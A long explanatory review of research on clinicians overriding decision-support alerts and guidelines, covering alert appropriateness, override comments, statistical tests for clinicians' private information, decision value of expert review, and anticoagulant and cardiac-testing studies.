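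Slight and colleagues first assessed each override by the pair of drugs involved. For example, they counted prescribing sildenafil with tamsulosin as inappropriate because the combination can cause a sharp fall in blood pressure. But if the clinician chose "patient has already tolerated combination", "no reasonable alternatives" or "other" as the reason, the case went to chart review. The same prescription could therefore pass or fail this stage depending on the reason chosen. Of the 496 overrides, 338 passed this stage.

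The researchers then checked whether the chart supported the stated reason or showed that the clinician had done what they promised. It did for 214 overrides. The share of overrides counted as appropriate therefore falls from 68% by the initial standard to 43% if the chart must also confirm the reason or the promised action.

Alsaidan and colleagues judged separately whether each alert followed the software's rules and whether each override suited the patient. Of the 307 cases, 246 had an appropriate alert and 244 had an appropriate override, so at least 183 must have had both, meaning the software worked as designed and the clinician was still right to override it.

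That pattern fits missing context, but often not the kind that only a clinician could supply. For example, a doctor who prescribes nine milligrams of warfarin has to combine tablets of different strengths, and the software may misclassify them as duplicates even though it has all the facts about the prescription.

The share of overrides judged appropriate also depends on the sample. In a pilot study at the same hospitals, reviewers judged 59% of overrides appropriate, compared with 79% in the main study. The pilot used randomly selected alerts, whereas the main sample included similar numbers of most alert types. The researchers also used the pilot to develop their criteria.

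Judging alerts by clinical importance can give a very different result. The Saudi alerts were appropriate 80% of the time by their own rules, but in *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses*, reviewers who asked whether alerts were clinically relevant accepted only 7.3%.

### Comments that expose faults in the tool

Free-text comments are more useful for finding faults than for counting causes, because developers can check a specific complaint against the software's rules. Aaron, McEvoy and colleagues did this in *Cranky comments* (2018) for the 120 alert rules that had at least 10 comments each at Partners HealthCare, a Boston hospital group. They classed 62 rules as broken because an alert had gone off contrary to the rule's stated logic, and another 13 as improvable because the rule did not account for an important fact in the patient's chart. These 75 rules made up 27% of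 all the rules in use.

One broken rule warned about low or missing potassium results in patients taking digoxin, a heart drug. It also went off when the laboratory had entered a word instead of a number, such as "hemolyzed" for a damaged blood sample. After the team fixed it, weekly alerts fell from 977 to 474. Another rule recommended a beta blocker for patients already taking one, carvedilol, because the software listed it under a different class of drug. Doctors also received reminders to order blood tests for patients who used cyclosporine only as eye drops.

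The clinicians who overrode these alerts were correcting the tool, but they needed no private information because the relevant facts were in the record. However, the study does not show that most overrides of the faulty rules were right, because a rule counted as broken if it produced a single false alert, and about half of the digoxin alerts remained after the repair.

The tone of the comments indicated faults better than their frequency did. Aaron and colleagues first ranked the rules by how often alerts drew a comment, and only eight of the top 20 had a fault, fewer than expected by chance. When they ranked the rules instead by the share of comments containing signs of annoyance, such as "stupid" or a row of exclamation marks, 16 of the top 20 had a fault.

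*Why do users override alerts?* (Liu, McCoy and colleagues, 2024) reports that clinicians at Vanderbilt University Medical Center wrote 85,886 comments on alerts in a year, too many to read quickly. The researchers had GPT-4 and two physicians separately summarise 3,919 comments on eight alerts. Five experts, who did not know who had written each summary, rated GPT-4's as more complete (3.4 out of 5 against 2.7) and about as clear and accurate as the physicians'.

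The difference could affect conclusions about why clinicians override alerts. For an alert recommending treatment to prevent blood clots, a physician's summary of the comments listed bleeding, low platelets, planned procedures, comfort care and refusal. GPT-4's summary included similar reasons but added that some patients were about to go home and some clinicians were not in charge of the patient's care. Leaving out those two reasons makes the overrides look more like medical decisions than they were.

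Neither GPT-4 nor the physicians had to check the comments against patients' charts, so a summary that matched the comments could still repeat false claims. Comments also give a biased picture of all overrides, because a clinician who closes an alert without reading it is unlikely to write a comment.

### Software that learns from overrides

Some developers want to use overrides to train the tool, so they need to know what kind of disagreement each override represents. Singh and colleagues propose a different response to each of their five types.

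| Type | Why the clinician overrides | Example | What should change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context | They know something about the patient that the tool does not | The patient says she has not been taking her medicine | The information the tool uses |
| Judgement | They have the same information and disagree | An experienced doctor declines a heart failure drug because of a high potassium result | The advice |
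| Workflow | They agree but lack the time, staff or equipment | There is no time to counsel the patient until next week | Nothing in the advice; developers leave the case out of training |
| Protocol | A local rule takes precedence | The clinic requires a cardiologist's approval | The tool's information about local rules |
| Capability | They lack the skill or confidence to act on the advice | A nurse practitioner has never started the drug and refers the patient | The support the clinician receives |

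The capability type has no counterpart among the four reasons in the OncoDoc2 model, and it matters most for training. In Singh and colleagues' hypothetical example, 35 of 50 doctors decline to start a heart failure drug because they doubt their own skill. Suppose all 35 refer the patient to a cardiologist instead. A standard way to learn from such choices, the Bradley–Terry model, gives each option a score and assumes that the difference between the scores determines how often people prefer one to the other. In its simplest form:

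probability of choosing referral = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*d*))

Here *d* is the score for referral minus the score for the drug. Since 70% of the doctors chose referral, *d* is ln(0.7 ÷ 0.3), or about 0.85. Because *d* is positive, the tool now ranks referral above the drug and stops recommending the better treatment.

The mistake is then hard to detect because doctors cannot accept or override a recommendation they never see, so there are no new responses to correct the scores. The override rate also falls, which makes the tool appear to have improved.

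Singh and colleagues propose to fix this by giving more weight to clinicians with more skill in the relevant area. Suppose the other 15 doctors are skilled and accept the advice. If each of their responses counts four times as much as an unskilled doctor's, the weighted count is 60 to 35 in favor of the drug. If each counts only twice as much, the count is still against the drug, 35 to 30. The result therefore depends on how accurately the tool can measure skill and how much weight the developers give it.

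The tool would estimate skill partly from how well its scores predict a clinician's choices. A doctor who often acts on information the tool lacks would be hard to predict, and might therefore look unskilled. The tool could then discount the overrides most useful for improving it. To avoid this, Singh and colleagues suggest looking at patterns in a clinician's overrides. A clinician who declines the same kind of treatment for nearly everyone may lack the skill to give it, while one whose overrides vary from patient to patient is more likely to be using context or judgement.

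They also recognise that skilled clinicians can share a bad habit, and that giving those clinicians extra weight would reinforce it. As a check, they propose comparing what the tool has learned with patient outcomes, allowing for the possibility that patients whose doctors override the advice were sicker to begin with.

The framework is untested. The paper, whose authors all work for the company Altitude, reports no results, only that validation is under way.

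### One log, several answers

An invented log shows how much the apparent causes depend on the method of review. Suppose clinicians override a reminder to prescribe a drug 100 times, for these reasons:

- In 20 cases, the clinician knew of a contraindication that the tool had missed. It was in the notes for 12 of these patients, and nobody had recorded it for the other eight.
- In 15 cases, the clinician had the same facts as the tool and disagreed.
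- In 20 cases, the clinician agreed but lacked the time or confidence to start the drug.
- In 45 cases, the clinician closed the reminder unread. By chance, 15 of these patients had a contraindication in their notes that the tool had missed.

The menu of override reasons offers "contraindicated", "disagree with advice" and "will address later". Clinicians who read the reminder answer truthfully, while those who didn't read it click the top option. In interviews, clinicians who never read the reminder look back at the notes and, if they find a contraindication, sincerely cite it as their reason.

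| Method | Missing context | Disagreement | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Menu with "will address later" at the top | 20 | 15 | 65 postponed |
| Menu with "contraindicated" at the top | 65 | 15 | 20 postponed |
| Chart review | 27 | 0 | 73 with no reason found |
| Chart review and interviews | 35 | 15 | 20 postponed, 30 with no reason found |

Changing the order of the options in the menu more than triples the share of overrides attributed to missing context. Chart review finds 27 such cases, which seems close to the true figure of 20, but it wrongly includes 15 overrides that were right by luck and misses eight contraindications that nobody recorded. Interviews find those eight but still count the 15 lucky overrides.

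The share of overrides judged appropriate also depends on which reasons the reviewer accepts. A reviewer who accepts only contraindications in the notes would approve 27 overrides. Accepting the clinicians' explanations and reasoned disagreements as well would raise that to 50.

The hospital could narrow the range by recording how long each reminder stayed on the screen. If a clinician closed it within half a second, a contraindication in the notes probably did not influence the decision. But a clinician who had seen the same reminder a hundred times might have recognised it at a glance and already known why it was wrong for that patient.

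## Whether clinicians know something the tool does not

Researchers can test whether clinicians have information that a tool lacks without asking them for their reasons or knowing what the information is. Suppose two patients have identical data, so the tool must give the same advice about both. A physician admits one to hospital and sends the other home. The admitted patient turns out to need urgent treatment, and the other recovers. One such pair could be luck, but if physicians choose correctly in nearly all of them, they are probably using information missing from the tool's data.

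Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, turned this idea into a statistical test and tried it on emergency physicians.

### How the test works

The test uses three pieces of information about each patient. *X* is the data available to the tool, *Y* is what happened to the patient, and *Ŷ* is the clinician's decision, treated as a prediction of *Y*. The null hypothesis, which the test tries to reject, is that the decision carries no further information about the outcome once *X* is known:

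*Y* ⊥ *Ŷ* | *X*

The symbol ⊥ means "is independent of" and the bar means "given". If the hypothesis is true, then among patients with the same data, those whom physicians admit should have bad outcomes no more often than those they send home. The test has four steps:

1. Pair up patients whose data are identical, or as similar as possible.
2. Toss a coin for each pair. If it lands heads, swap the two decisions but leave the outcomes alone.
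3. Count the errors in the reshuffled decisions.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, and work out how often the reshuffled decisions contain fewer errors than the physicians made, counting ties as half.

The result is a p-value. A small one means that chance rarely does as well as the physicians did.

### Patients with bleeding in the gut

Alur and colleagues used the records of 3,617 patients who came to three American hospitals with acute bleeding in the gut between 2014 and 2018. Guidelines recommend the Glasgow-Blatchford score for judging how dangerous such bleeding is. Its nine inputs are the patient's sex, pulse, blood pressure, two blood tests, and any fainting, black stools, heart failure or liver disease. Scores range from 0 to 23, and patients who score 0 or 1 can usually go home.

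The researchers treated each admission as a prediction that the patient would have an adverse outcome. An adverse outcome meant urgent treatment in hospital to stop the bleeding, death within 30 days, or a return to hospital within 30 days of going home. About 42% of patients had at least one of these.

The smallest version of the test used 100 pairs of patients with identical inputs. Swapping the decisions within a pair could affect the result only if the two patients differed in both decision and outcome, and only six pairs did. In five of them, physicians had admitted the patient who had the adverse outcome and sent the other home, so a swap would turn two correct decisions into two errors. In the sixth, they had got both patients wrong, so a swap would correct both decisions.

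Six coin tosses have 64 equally likely results. The reshuffled decisions beat the physicians' in only one of them, where the sixth pair is swapped and the other five are not. They tie in six, either when no pair is swapped or when the sixth is swapped along with exactly one of the other five. Counting each tie as half gives 1 + 6/2 = 4 results out of 64, or 0.0625. Alur and colleagues got 0.061 because they used 1,000 random reshuffles instead of listing every possibility.

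That narrowly misses the usual 5% threshold for significance, but six pairs provide very little evidence. With more pairs, chance becomes a much less plausible explanation.

| Pairs | Pairs that could affect the result | Physicians right about both patients | Physicians wrong about both patients | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 | 5 | 1 | 0.061 |
| 250 | 13 | 12 | 1 | 0.003 |
| 500 | 23 | 21 | 2 | below 0.001 |
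| 1,000 | 44 | 42 | 2 | below 0.001 |
| 1,808 | 70 | 66 | 4 | below 0.001 |

The test with 1,000 pairs is the most convincing because it is the largest in which every pair matched on all nine inputs; in the test with 1,808 pairs, 265 did not match exactly. Physicians were right in 42 of the 44 pairs that could affect the result. The result also doesn't depend on how much worse one considers missing a dangerous bleed than admitting someone needlessly, because each of these swaps adds or removes one error of each kind.

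### How physicians can be less accurate but know more

The physicians' decisions were correct for 55% of patients. Simply admitting everyone who scored above 1 would have been correct for 60%.

Nearly all the physicians' errors were needless admissions. They admitted 99% of the patients who went on to have an adverse outcome, but sent home only 24% of those who did not. The rule based on the score would have admitted 98% of the first group and sent home 33% of the second. Accuracy gives equal weight to an unnecessary night in hospital and sending home a patient with a dangerous bleed, which few physicians would accept. The most accurate rule, at 79%, was to admit only patients who scored above 7, but it would have sent home 27% of the patients who had an adverse outcome.

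A cautious physician can admit far too many patients and still be good at picking the few who can safely go home. Overall accuracy depends on both how many patients the physician admits and how well the physician chooses them. The swap test separates the two because swapping decisions changes which patients are admitted but not how many.

Alur and colleagues also demonstrated this with simulated data. The outcome was *Y* = *X* + *U* + noise, where the algorithm saw only *X* and the expert saw both *X* and *U*. The expert used only the signs of *X* and *U*, with some random error added. The expert's average squared error was 2.67, twice the algorithm's 1.33, but the test still detected the expert's extra information in 94% of simulated datasets. When the researchers also matched pairs on *U*, so that the expert had no extra information, the test gave a false positive in 3% of datasets.

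The test can also miss real information. In another simulation, with 200 patients, it reliably detected the expert's information only if the expert correctly told apart about three quarters of the matched pairs. If a hospital runs the test on a small sample and finds nothing, its clinicians may still be adding information.

### Other explanations for the result

The physicians' extra information may have been easy to obtain. The score does not include anticoagulants, for example, which make bleeding worse. If a patient mentions an anticoagulant that nobody has recorded, the physician has found something like Meehl's broken leg. But if the drug is on the medication list, a tool that read the list would have the same information. The result shows that physicians had information beyond the score's nine inputs, but a modern model can use far more than nine.

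The score also converts blood tests and vital signs into a few broad bands, so physicians might simply have looked at the exact numbers. The researchers checked this by pairing patients on their exact values. No two patients matched perfectly, but in 1,000 close pairs, physicians were right about both patients in 36 and wrong about both in six. The exact numbers therefore don't seem to explain most of the result.

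A more serious problem is that admission can affect the outcome. Suppose a physician tosses a coin to decide which of two identical patients to admit, and both would stop bleeding without treatment. A specialist might treat the admitted patient anyway, because that patient is in hospital. The study would then record an adverse outcome for the admitted patient and none for the other, and count both decisions as correct.

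Alur and colleagues argue that their data largely avoid this problem, because specialists, not the emergency physicians, usually decided whether to treat the bleeding, and because the records show which discharged patients came back. But specialists could treat only the patients they saw, and the records did not include patients who went to a hospital outside the system. The researchers also matched patients on the nine inputs alone, so the two patients in a pair could come from different hospitals. If one hospital both admitted and treated patients more readily than another, that alone could make its physicians look well informed. The 42 to 2 result may therefore overstate what physicians knew.

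*A Bayesian Model for Multi-stage Censoring* (Sadhuka, Lin and colleagues, 2025) addresses unseen outcomes using data from a Boston hospital that recorded deaths only among admitted patients. The model assumes that clinicians judge each patient's risk partly from unrecorded signs, such as slurred speech, and admit patients whose risk exceeds a threshold. In simulations, it predicted hidden outcomes better than models that did not account for the missing data. But because it assumes that clinicians have unrecorded information, it cannot test whether they do.

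When a decision is itself a treatment, the test can indicate expertise where there is none. If a doctor gives an effective drug to one of two identical patients at random, the treated patient will tend to do better, so the decision and the outcome will be linked even though the doctor knew nothing extra. Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues (2025), in *Discretion in the Loop*, encountered this problem when studying advisers at an American university, where software flagged students at risk of dropping out. Five kinds of help from advisers were linked to students' later results in ways that the recorded data did not explain. The researchers proved that such a link is necessary but not sufficient for expert targeting, and that observational data alone cannot establish whether such targeting occurred.

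They then read the advisers' notes to see what the extra information might be, and found mentions of money troubles, career goals and personal circumstances. Hospitals could do the same with clinicians' notes, although the reason a clinician writes down may not be the one that led to the decision.

The bleeding study did not examine how physicians responded to advice on a screen, so their decisions were not overrides in the usual sense. The study is still relevant because any rule based only on the nine inputs must give the same advice for patients whose inputs match. Whenever physicians treated two such patients differently, one of the decisions departed from the rule. But physicians who had seen the advice might have decided differently, for example by following it against their own judgement.

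### Patients whom algorithms cannot tell apart

As a tool uses more inputs, fewer patients match on all of them. Even with nine inputs, 2,893 of the bleeding patients fell into 669 groups, most containing only a handful of people. With groups that small, researchers can show that physicians add information on average, but not for which patients. Pairing patients who are similar but not identical can also produce false positives. In one simulation with 500 patients and three inputs, the test wrongly detected expertise in every run when it had to pair all the patients.

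One solution is to match patients on the tool's output instead of its inputs. When Alur and colleagues paired patients with the same Glasgow-Blatchford score, physicians were right about both patients in 36 of 1,000 pairs and wrong about both in three. This approach works for a model of any size, but it shows only that clinicians know something the model's prediction leaves out. A better model might extract the same information from the same data.

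Alur, Laine and colleagues (2024), in *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making*, developed an approach between these two. The researcher chooses a class of models that a hospital could realistically use, then looks for groups of patients whom no model in the class can usefully tell apart. A group *S* meets this standard if, for every model *f* in the class:

|Cov(*f*(*X*), *Y* | *X* in *S*)| ≤ α

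Covariance (Cov) measures how closely two quantities rise and fall together. In a group of patients where the covariance between the models' predictions and patients' outcomes is within a small tolerance (α) of zero, the predictions have almost no relation to what happens to those patients. If physicians' decisions are related to outcomes in that group, the physicians are adding something that the models lack.

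The strength of that relation also determines how much the physicians can help. Within each group, a straight-line prediction based on the physician's decision has a lower mean squared error than any model in the class, by at least 4 × Cov(*Y*, *Ŷ*)² − 2α. If the covariance is 0.1 and α is close to zero, the improvement is at least about 0.04.

To group the bleeding patients, the researchers considered all decision trees with up to three successive splits on the nine inputs and the score. This produced seven groups. Among 724 patients set aside for testing, physicians' decisions still helped predict adverse outcomes within groups. But adding them reduced the mean squared error across all patients only from 0.144 to 0.136, a difference that could be due to chance.

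The groups may be more useful for deciding when to ask a physician. For each group, a hospital could admit everyone, send everyone home, or let physicians decide. One such policy left decisions to physicians only in the group where their judgement added most, and automated the other 86%. It admitted 97.4% of patients who had an adverse outcome and 53.6% of those who did not, compared with 99.7% and 77.0% for physicians alone.

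For every 1,000 patients like these, the policy would avoid about 136 needless admissions but send home about 10 more people who would have an adverse outcome. Its detection rate would be below the 99% set in guidelines. The figures may also be too favourable, because the researchers compared 2,187 possible policies on the same 724 patients and highlighted some of the best.

### Richer models and chest X-rays

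*Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (Alur, Raghavan and Shah, 2024) applied the same framework to models that read whole images. It compared eight deep-learning models with three radiologists at detecting a collapsed lung on 500 chest X-rays. The majority view of five other radiologists served as the correct answer. On average, the three radiologists were no better than the models.

All eight models classified the same 148 X-rays (29.6% of the total) as showing a collapse, so their results did not separate the patients in this group who had one from those who did not. The radiologists could distinguish them to some extent, and one correctly cleared 42.9% of those without a collapse.

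The radiologists saw only the X-rays, so they had no private information about the patients and must have interpreted the same images in ways the models did not. The correct answers also came from other radiologists, so any habit the profession shares would have counted as expertise.

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, avoided that problem by using blood tests for heart trouble as the outcome. They compared five image models with radiologists' reports from ordinary care. To measure what the reports added, they estimated how well an ideal decision-maker could predict the blood results from a model's output alone and from the output and the report together. For all five models, the reports and the model's output each contained information that the other lacked.

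This is better evidence that clinicians can contribute something even when the software reads the whole image. But the reports may reflect facts about the patient as well as the image, and the study did not separate the two. It also measured how useful the information could be if used perfectly, and real clinicians do not use it perfectly.

### Having information and deciding well

The collapsed-lung study shows that extra information can be of little use if people act on it directly. The published percentages imply that 106 of the 148 patients in the group had a collapsed lung and 42 did not. The models reported a collapse in all 148, so they were right about 106. The table shows what would have happened if each radiologist had overruled the models.

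| | Correctly cleared | Collapses missed | Right overall, out of 148 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All eight models | 0 | 0 | 106 |
| Radiologist 1 | 18 | 17 | 107 |
| Radiologist 2 | 20 | 29 | 97 |
| Radiologist 3 | 8 | 7 | 107 |

All three radiologists had information the models lacked, since they cleared a larger share of the healthy patients than of the sick ones. But if they had overruled the models, two of them would each have gained only one correct answer, and the third would have lost nine. If missing a collapse is worse than a false alarm, all three would have done harm.

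Accurate information can also make no difference to a decision. Suppose a tool estimates a patient's risk of disease at 30%, and a physician's examination will change that to either 45% or 15%, with equal probability. If a missed disease and a needless treatment are equally bad, treatment is worthwhile only above 50%. The patient goes untreated whatever the physician finds, so the examination has no value for this decision.

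If missing the disease is instead five times as bad as treating needlessly, treatment is worthwhile above a risk of one in six, or about 17%, so the tool recommends it at 30%. The physician learns the same thing from the examination as in the previous case, but should now override the tool if the risk falls to 15%. At that risk, the expected harm is 0.85 needless treatments if the physician treats and the equivalent of 5 × 0.15 = 0.75 if not. The override saves 0.10, and since it happens half the time, the examination is worth 0.05 on average.

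Shah, Mandal and Azhar (2026) proved the general rule behind this example in *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value*. The value of consulting a clinician equals the average loss from sticking with the tool's choice after hearing from the clinician. If nothing the clinician might say would change the best choice, consulting them has zero value, no matter how much it improves the prediction.

The researchers tested this on 500 chest X-rays with five radiologists, five conditions and one model. The radiologists' readings improved the predictions by about as much as raising the probability given to the correct answer from 50% to 74%. The researchers then looked at the 10% of cases in which radiologist and model disagreed most. When a missed disease and a false alarm were counted as equally bad, the radiologist's reading had no estimated value for the decision in 11.2% of these cases. That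 share rose to 28.3% when a missed disease was counted as five times worse, and to 97.4% when a false alarm was.

The last figure is striking, but it depends on weighing the errors in a way few doctors would unless the treatment was dangerous. Shah and colleagues also argue that tests like the one in the bleeding study measure the wrong thing. That criticism is less persuasive for the bleeding study itself because it examined real admissions, where whatever the physicians knew had already affected what they did.

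The difference between improving a prediction and improving a decision matters more when a hospital has to choose which cases a clinician should review. Shah and colleagues simulated a hospital where radiologists could check only 10 of every 100 X-rays, and treated false positives and false negatives as equally bad. The hospital made about five more correct decisions per 100 X-rays when it chose the cases where the radiologist was likely to add most to the prediction, and about nine more when it chose those where the radiologist was most likely to change the decision for the better.

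## Whether patients do better when clinicians depart from the advice

Clinicians can have information that a tool lacks and still use it badly, so some researchers study patient outcomes. If overrides reflect good judgement, patients should do at least as well as they would have under the advice, whereas mistaken overrides should cause some harm that the advice would have prevented.

It is hard to tell whether patients do better when clinicians depart from the advice, mainly because nobody sees what would have happened if they had followed it. Suppose physicians withhold a recommended drug from 100 frail patients, of whom 20 die within a year, and give it to 100 sturdier patients, of whom 10 die. The drug seems to halve the death rate. But if 25 of the frail patients would have died while taking it, withholding it saved five lives. Physicians often depart from the advice for reasons, such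 as frailty, that also affect the outcome. The follow-up scans of patients whose clot warnings radiologists had rejected have the same weakness.

Researchers therefore need to estimate the missing outcome another way. They can use randomised trials, in which treatment was assigned at random, or cases where scheduling happened to send similar patients to doctors with different habits.

### Anticoagulants for an irregular heartbeat

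In *Fixing Misallocation with Guidelines*, Abaluck, Agha and colleagues (2020) used trials to assess the decisions of nearly 5,800 physicians in the US Veterans Health Administration, who treated about 113,000 patients with newly diagnosed atrial fibrillation between 2002 and 2013. From 2006, American guidelines recommended anticoagulants for patients who scored two or more on CHADS2, the stroke-risk score that the Dutch tool for general practitioners also used.

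The researchers dated each physician's first use of the guideline by the first mention of the score in their clinical notes. After that mention, physicians' prescribing rates fell by 4.9 percentage points among patients with low scores and rose by 1.6 points among those with high scores. The same physicians still departed from the guideline in more than 40% of cases, so most departures were not due to ignorance of it. The guideline was a published document, and physicians did not necessarily have a recommendation on the screen when they departed from it.

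The next step was to estimate who benefits from the drug. For patients with characteristics *x*, the average effect is:

τ(*x*) = E[*Y*(1) − *Y*(0) | *X* = *x*]

Here *Y*(1) is 1 if the patient would have a stroke within a year on the drug and 0 if not. *Y*(0) is defined the same way for the patient without the drug, and E means the average. If τ is −0.04, the drug prevents four strokes per 100 such patients.

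The researchers had individual records from eight trials that randomly assigned patients to an anticoagulant or a comparison group. They used a causal forest, a machine-learning method that repeatedly divides patients into groups, compares outcomes with and without the drug in each group, and averages the results. To check the predictions, they estimated the effects in each trial using only data from the other trials. The predictions for strokes passed this check. For bleeding, the method found no reliable differences between patients, so they assumed that the drug causes 1.9 extra bleeds per 100 patients a year, whoever takes it.

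They then applied these estimates to the veterans. Physicians had treated 49.8% of patients and prevented an estimated 49.8% of the strokes that treating everyone would have prevented, the same share expected if they had treated that many patients chosen at random.

Abaluck, Agha and colleagues (2022) revised the figures in a later version of the study. The table compares ways of choosing the same number of patients to treat. The stroke numbers are per 10,000 patients per year, calculated from the published percentages.

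| How patients are chosen | Strokes prevented, first version | Strokes prevented, 2022 version |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians' actual choices | 371 (49.8% of those preventable) | 202 (49.4%) |
| Highest CHADS2 scores first | 440 (59%) | 230 (56.3%) |
| Largest predicted benefit first | 462 (62%) | 247 (60.3%) |

The study's headline result, that stricter adherence could prevent 24% more strokes, comes from its first version and assumes that physicians follow the best ranking, which no guideline contained. Following the existing score would have prevented 18% more strokes. The 2022 version lowered these gains to 22% and 14%, and the number of additional strokes that the best ranking would have prevented fell from 91 to 45.

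The researchers also looked for signs that the physicians had relevant information that was missing from the guideline. Body weight, haemoglobin and smoking all helped to predict who would benefit, although the score does not include them. If physicians had been choosing the patients who would benefit most, their prescriptions should have followed these differences, but they barely did. The researchers then added recorded facts that might make a physician cautious, such as dizziness, fractures, liver disease, alcohol abuse and earlier bleeds. These explained little of the remaining variation in who got the drug. How reliably patients were expected to take warfarin did not explain the pattern either.

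All these checks rely on recorded facts. Abaluck and colleagues also calculated the physicians' results from predicted benefits, so the results don't reflect any benefit from withholding the drug because a patient looked unsteady on her feet. They acknowledge that their method understates how well the physicians did if the physicians had private information about who would benefit. The study of patients with bleeding in the gut could detect such information because it compared decisions with what happened to each patient.

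There is some direct evidence that physicians misjudge the risk of bleeding from warfarin. The researchers cite a survey in which physicians put the rate of brain bleeds caused by the drug at more than ten times the rate found in research. They also cite a study in which physicians' prescribing changed after one of their own patients had bled on it. A physician who withholds warfarin for this reason does so deliberately, but on the basis of a mistaken estimate of the risk.

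### Patients with many illnesses

The results depended heavily on the assumption that everyone faces the same added risk of bleeding. When Abaluck, Agha and colleagues (2025) dropped this assumption in *Are Guidelines Worth Following?*, they concluded that strictly following the guidelines might leave patients worse off than treating them at random.

The new analysis starts from the veterans' higher risk of bleeding without the drug, which averaged 5.0%, compared with 2.7% in the trials' comparison groups. Veterans who stood to gain most from stroke prevention also tended to have a higher risk of bleeding. The trials could not show whether the drug is more dangerous for such patients, so the researchers considered two possibilities. Either the extra bleeding from the drug is unrelated to how much a patient benefits, or it rises in proportion to the patient's existing risk of bleeding.

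This could reverse the guideline's ranking. In an invented example, the drug causes two extra bleeds per 100 patients on average, and a bleed is as bad as a stroke.

| Patient | Strokes prevented per 100 | Extra bleeds if equal for everyone | Extra bleeds if proportional to risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many illnesses, 10% risk of bleeding | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| Few illnesses, 2.5% risk of bleeding | 4 | 2 | 1 |

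If the extra bleeding is the same for everyone, the drug prevents a net four events per 100 sicker patients and two per 100 healthier ones, so the sicker patients should come first. If the extra bleeding is proportional to risk, the net benefit is two per 100 for the sicker patients and three for the healthier ones. A score that counts only the risk of stroke ranks the sicker patients first in both cases.

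The researchers' estimate of how well physicians perform depends heavily on what they assume about bleeding caused by the drug. None of the physicians in their simulation did better than the CHADS2 score if this bleeding is unrelated to benefit, but more than 90% did if it is proportional to existing risk. The physicians seem to have weighed the benefit against the risk of bleeding, which the score does not measure.

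The trials are only weak evidence about which possibility is right. In trials whose patients bled more without the drug, the drug did not clearly cause more extra bleeding, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule that out. The researchers also used the veterans' records to predict which trial patients were likely to bleed. Among patients taking the drug, those with high predictions did bleed more, which favours the second possibility. However, the predictions failed among patients not taking it, so they may not measure underlying bleeding risk well.

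Given this uncertainty, the researchers looked for the rule with the best worst-case result across the two possibilities. Under this rule, the treated patients have the same average bleeding risk as patients in general, so a hospital would leave some people with high stroke scores untreated. Chan, one of the researchers, reports that the rule may do significantly better than physicians' current decisions, and that ranking patients by how likely physicians as a group would be to treat them works better than strict adherence to the known guidelines. The second finding is evidence for physicians' pooled judgement, but not for every physician's judgement, because individuals varied widely in how often they prescribed.

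Life expectancy is another reason for caution. A patient who dies of cancer in six months cannot benefit from a drug that would prevent a stroke next year. Guidelines do not take this problem into account. Shah, van Walraven and colleagues examined it using 12 trials in *Overestimation of anticoagulant benefit in patients with atrial fibrillation*, and found that the usual estimates of benefit are too high for patients with little time left. Brunetti, Presta and colleagues (2025) think physicians who don't prescribe anticoagulants to older patients likely often make that choice deliberately, because the net benefit is uncertain.

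The first version of the study partly accounted for frailty by reallocating the drug only among patients with a similar risk of death. In that calculation, the best ranking still prevented 19% more strokes than physicians had. But the calculation also assumed equal bleeding, so it cannot show whether physicians were right to withhold the drug from patients with many illnesses.

### Strokes are not all that patients care about

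Even a perfect estimate of strokes and bleeds would leave out what patients think of the treatment. Warfarin requires regular blood tests, and some people may dread a bleed more than a stroke. Abaluck and colleagues assume that the costs of treatment and monitoring are negligible beside its clinical benefits. A patient who would rather run a small risk of stroke than organise her life around clinic visits might disagree. If her physician departed from the guideline as she wanted, the study would count that as an error.

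But such preferences would have to be very common to explain why physicians prescribed an anticoagulant to fewer than 55% of the veterans for whom the guideline recommended one. Abaluck and colleagues cite a 1994 study in which 93% of patients offered warfarin accepted it. At that rate, about seven in every 100 of these veterans would have refused, but at least 45 went without. In the Mayo Clinic's chart review, only one of 91 patients refused.

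The 93% may be too high, since physicians in the older study may have offered warfarin mainly to patients they expected to accept. But even if a fifth of patients disliked the drug, regardless of their stroke risk, physicians who followed the guideline for everyone else would still have treated far more high scorers than low scorers. The physicians actually treated patients with the highest scores slightly less often than patients with middling ones. Patients' preferences could explain that only if the people most likely to have a stroke were also the most reluctant to take a drug that prevents it.

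Such reluctance is harder to dismiss if the drug is more dangerous for these patients. According to the 2022 estimates, the drug prevents about six strokes and causes 1.9 bleeds per 100 patients with an unusually large benefit. Such a patient has reason to refuse only if she considers a bleed more than three times as bad as a stroke, or strongly dislikes the treatment itself. If her risk of bleeding from the drug is twice the average, she has reason to refuse if she considers a bleed only 1.6 times as bad, a view more people might reasonably hold.

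Preferences alone therefore seem unable to explain most of the departures. They could explain more when combined with a higher risk of bleeding, but the veterans' records do not show what physicians told patients about either risk or how patients replied.

### Testing for a heart attack

Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2019), in *Diagnosing Physician Error*, found a way to separate physicians' mistakes from decisions based on private information, without knowing what the physicians knew. They studied 246,265 visits to the emergency department of a leading American hospital between 2010 and 2015, where physicians had to decide which patients to test for a blocked heart artery. The definitive test is catheterisation, in which a cardiologist passes an instrument into the arteries, injects dye and looks for the blockage on an X-ray. Some patients first have a stress test, which is less invasive.

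The researchers trained an algorithm on two thirds of the data to predict what a test would find, then compared its predictions with physicians' decisions in the remaining third. The physicians never saw the predictions and so could not override them, but the comparison shows what might happen if they disagreed with such a tool.

To learn who was right when physicians and the algorithm disagreed, Mullainathan and Obermeyer used the algorithm to find groups of patients physicians might be misjudging, then checked what happened to them. If physicians test a group and almost never find a blockage, they are testing that group too much. If they leave a group untested because they have seen something reassuring, few of those patients should return with heart trouble.

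Physicians both overtested low-risk patients and undertested high-risk ones. Taken together, the tests cost $89,714 for each year of life saved, which many health economists would consider good value. But 62% of them cost more than $150,000 per year of life, because physicians had tested patients who were predictably at low risk. Untested patients whom the algorithm considered high-risk suffered serious heart problems within 30 days at rates well above the level at which clinical guidelines call for testing. A third of these events led to death.

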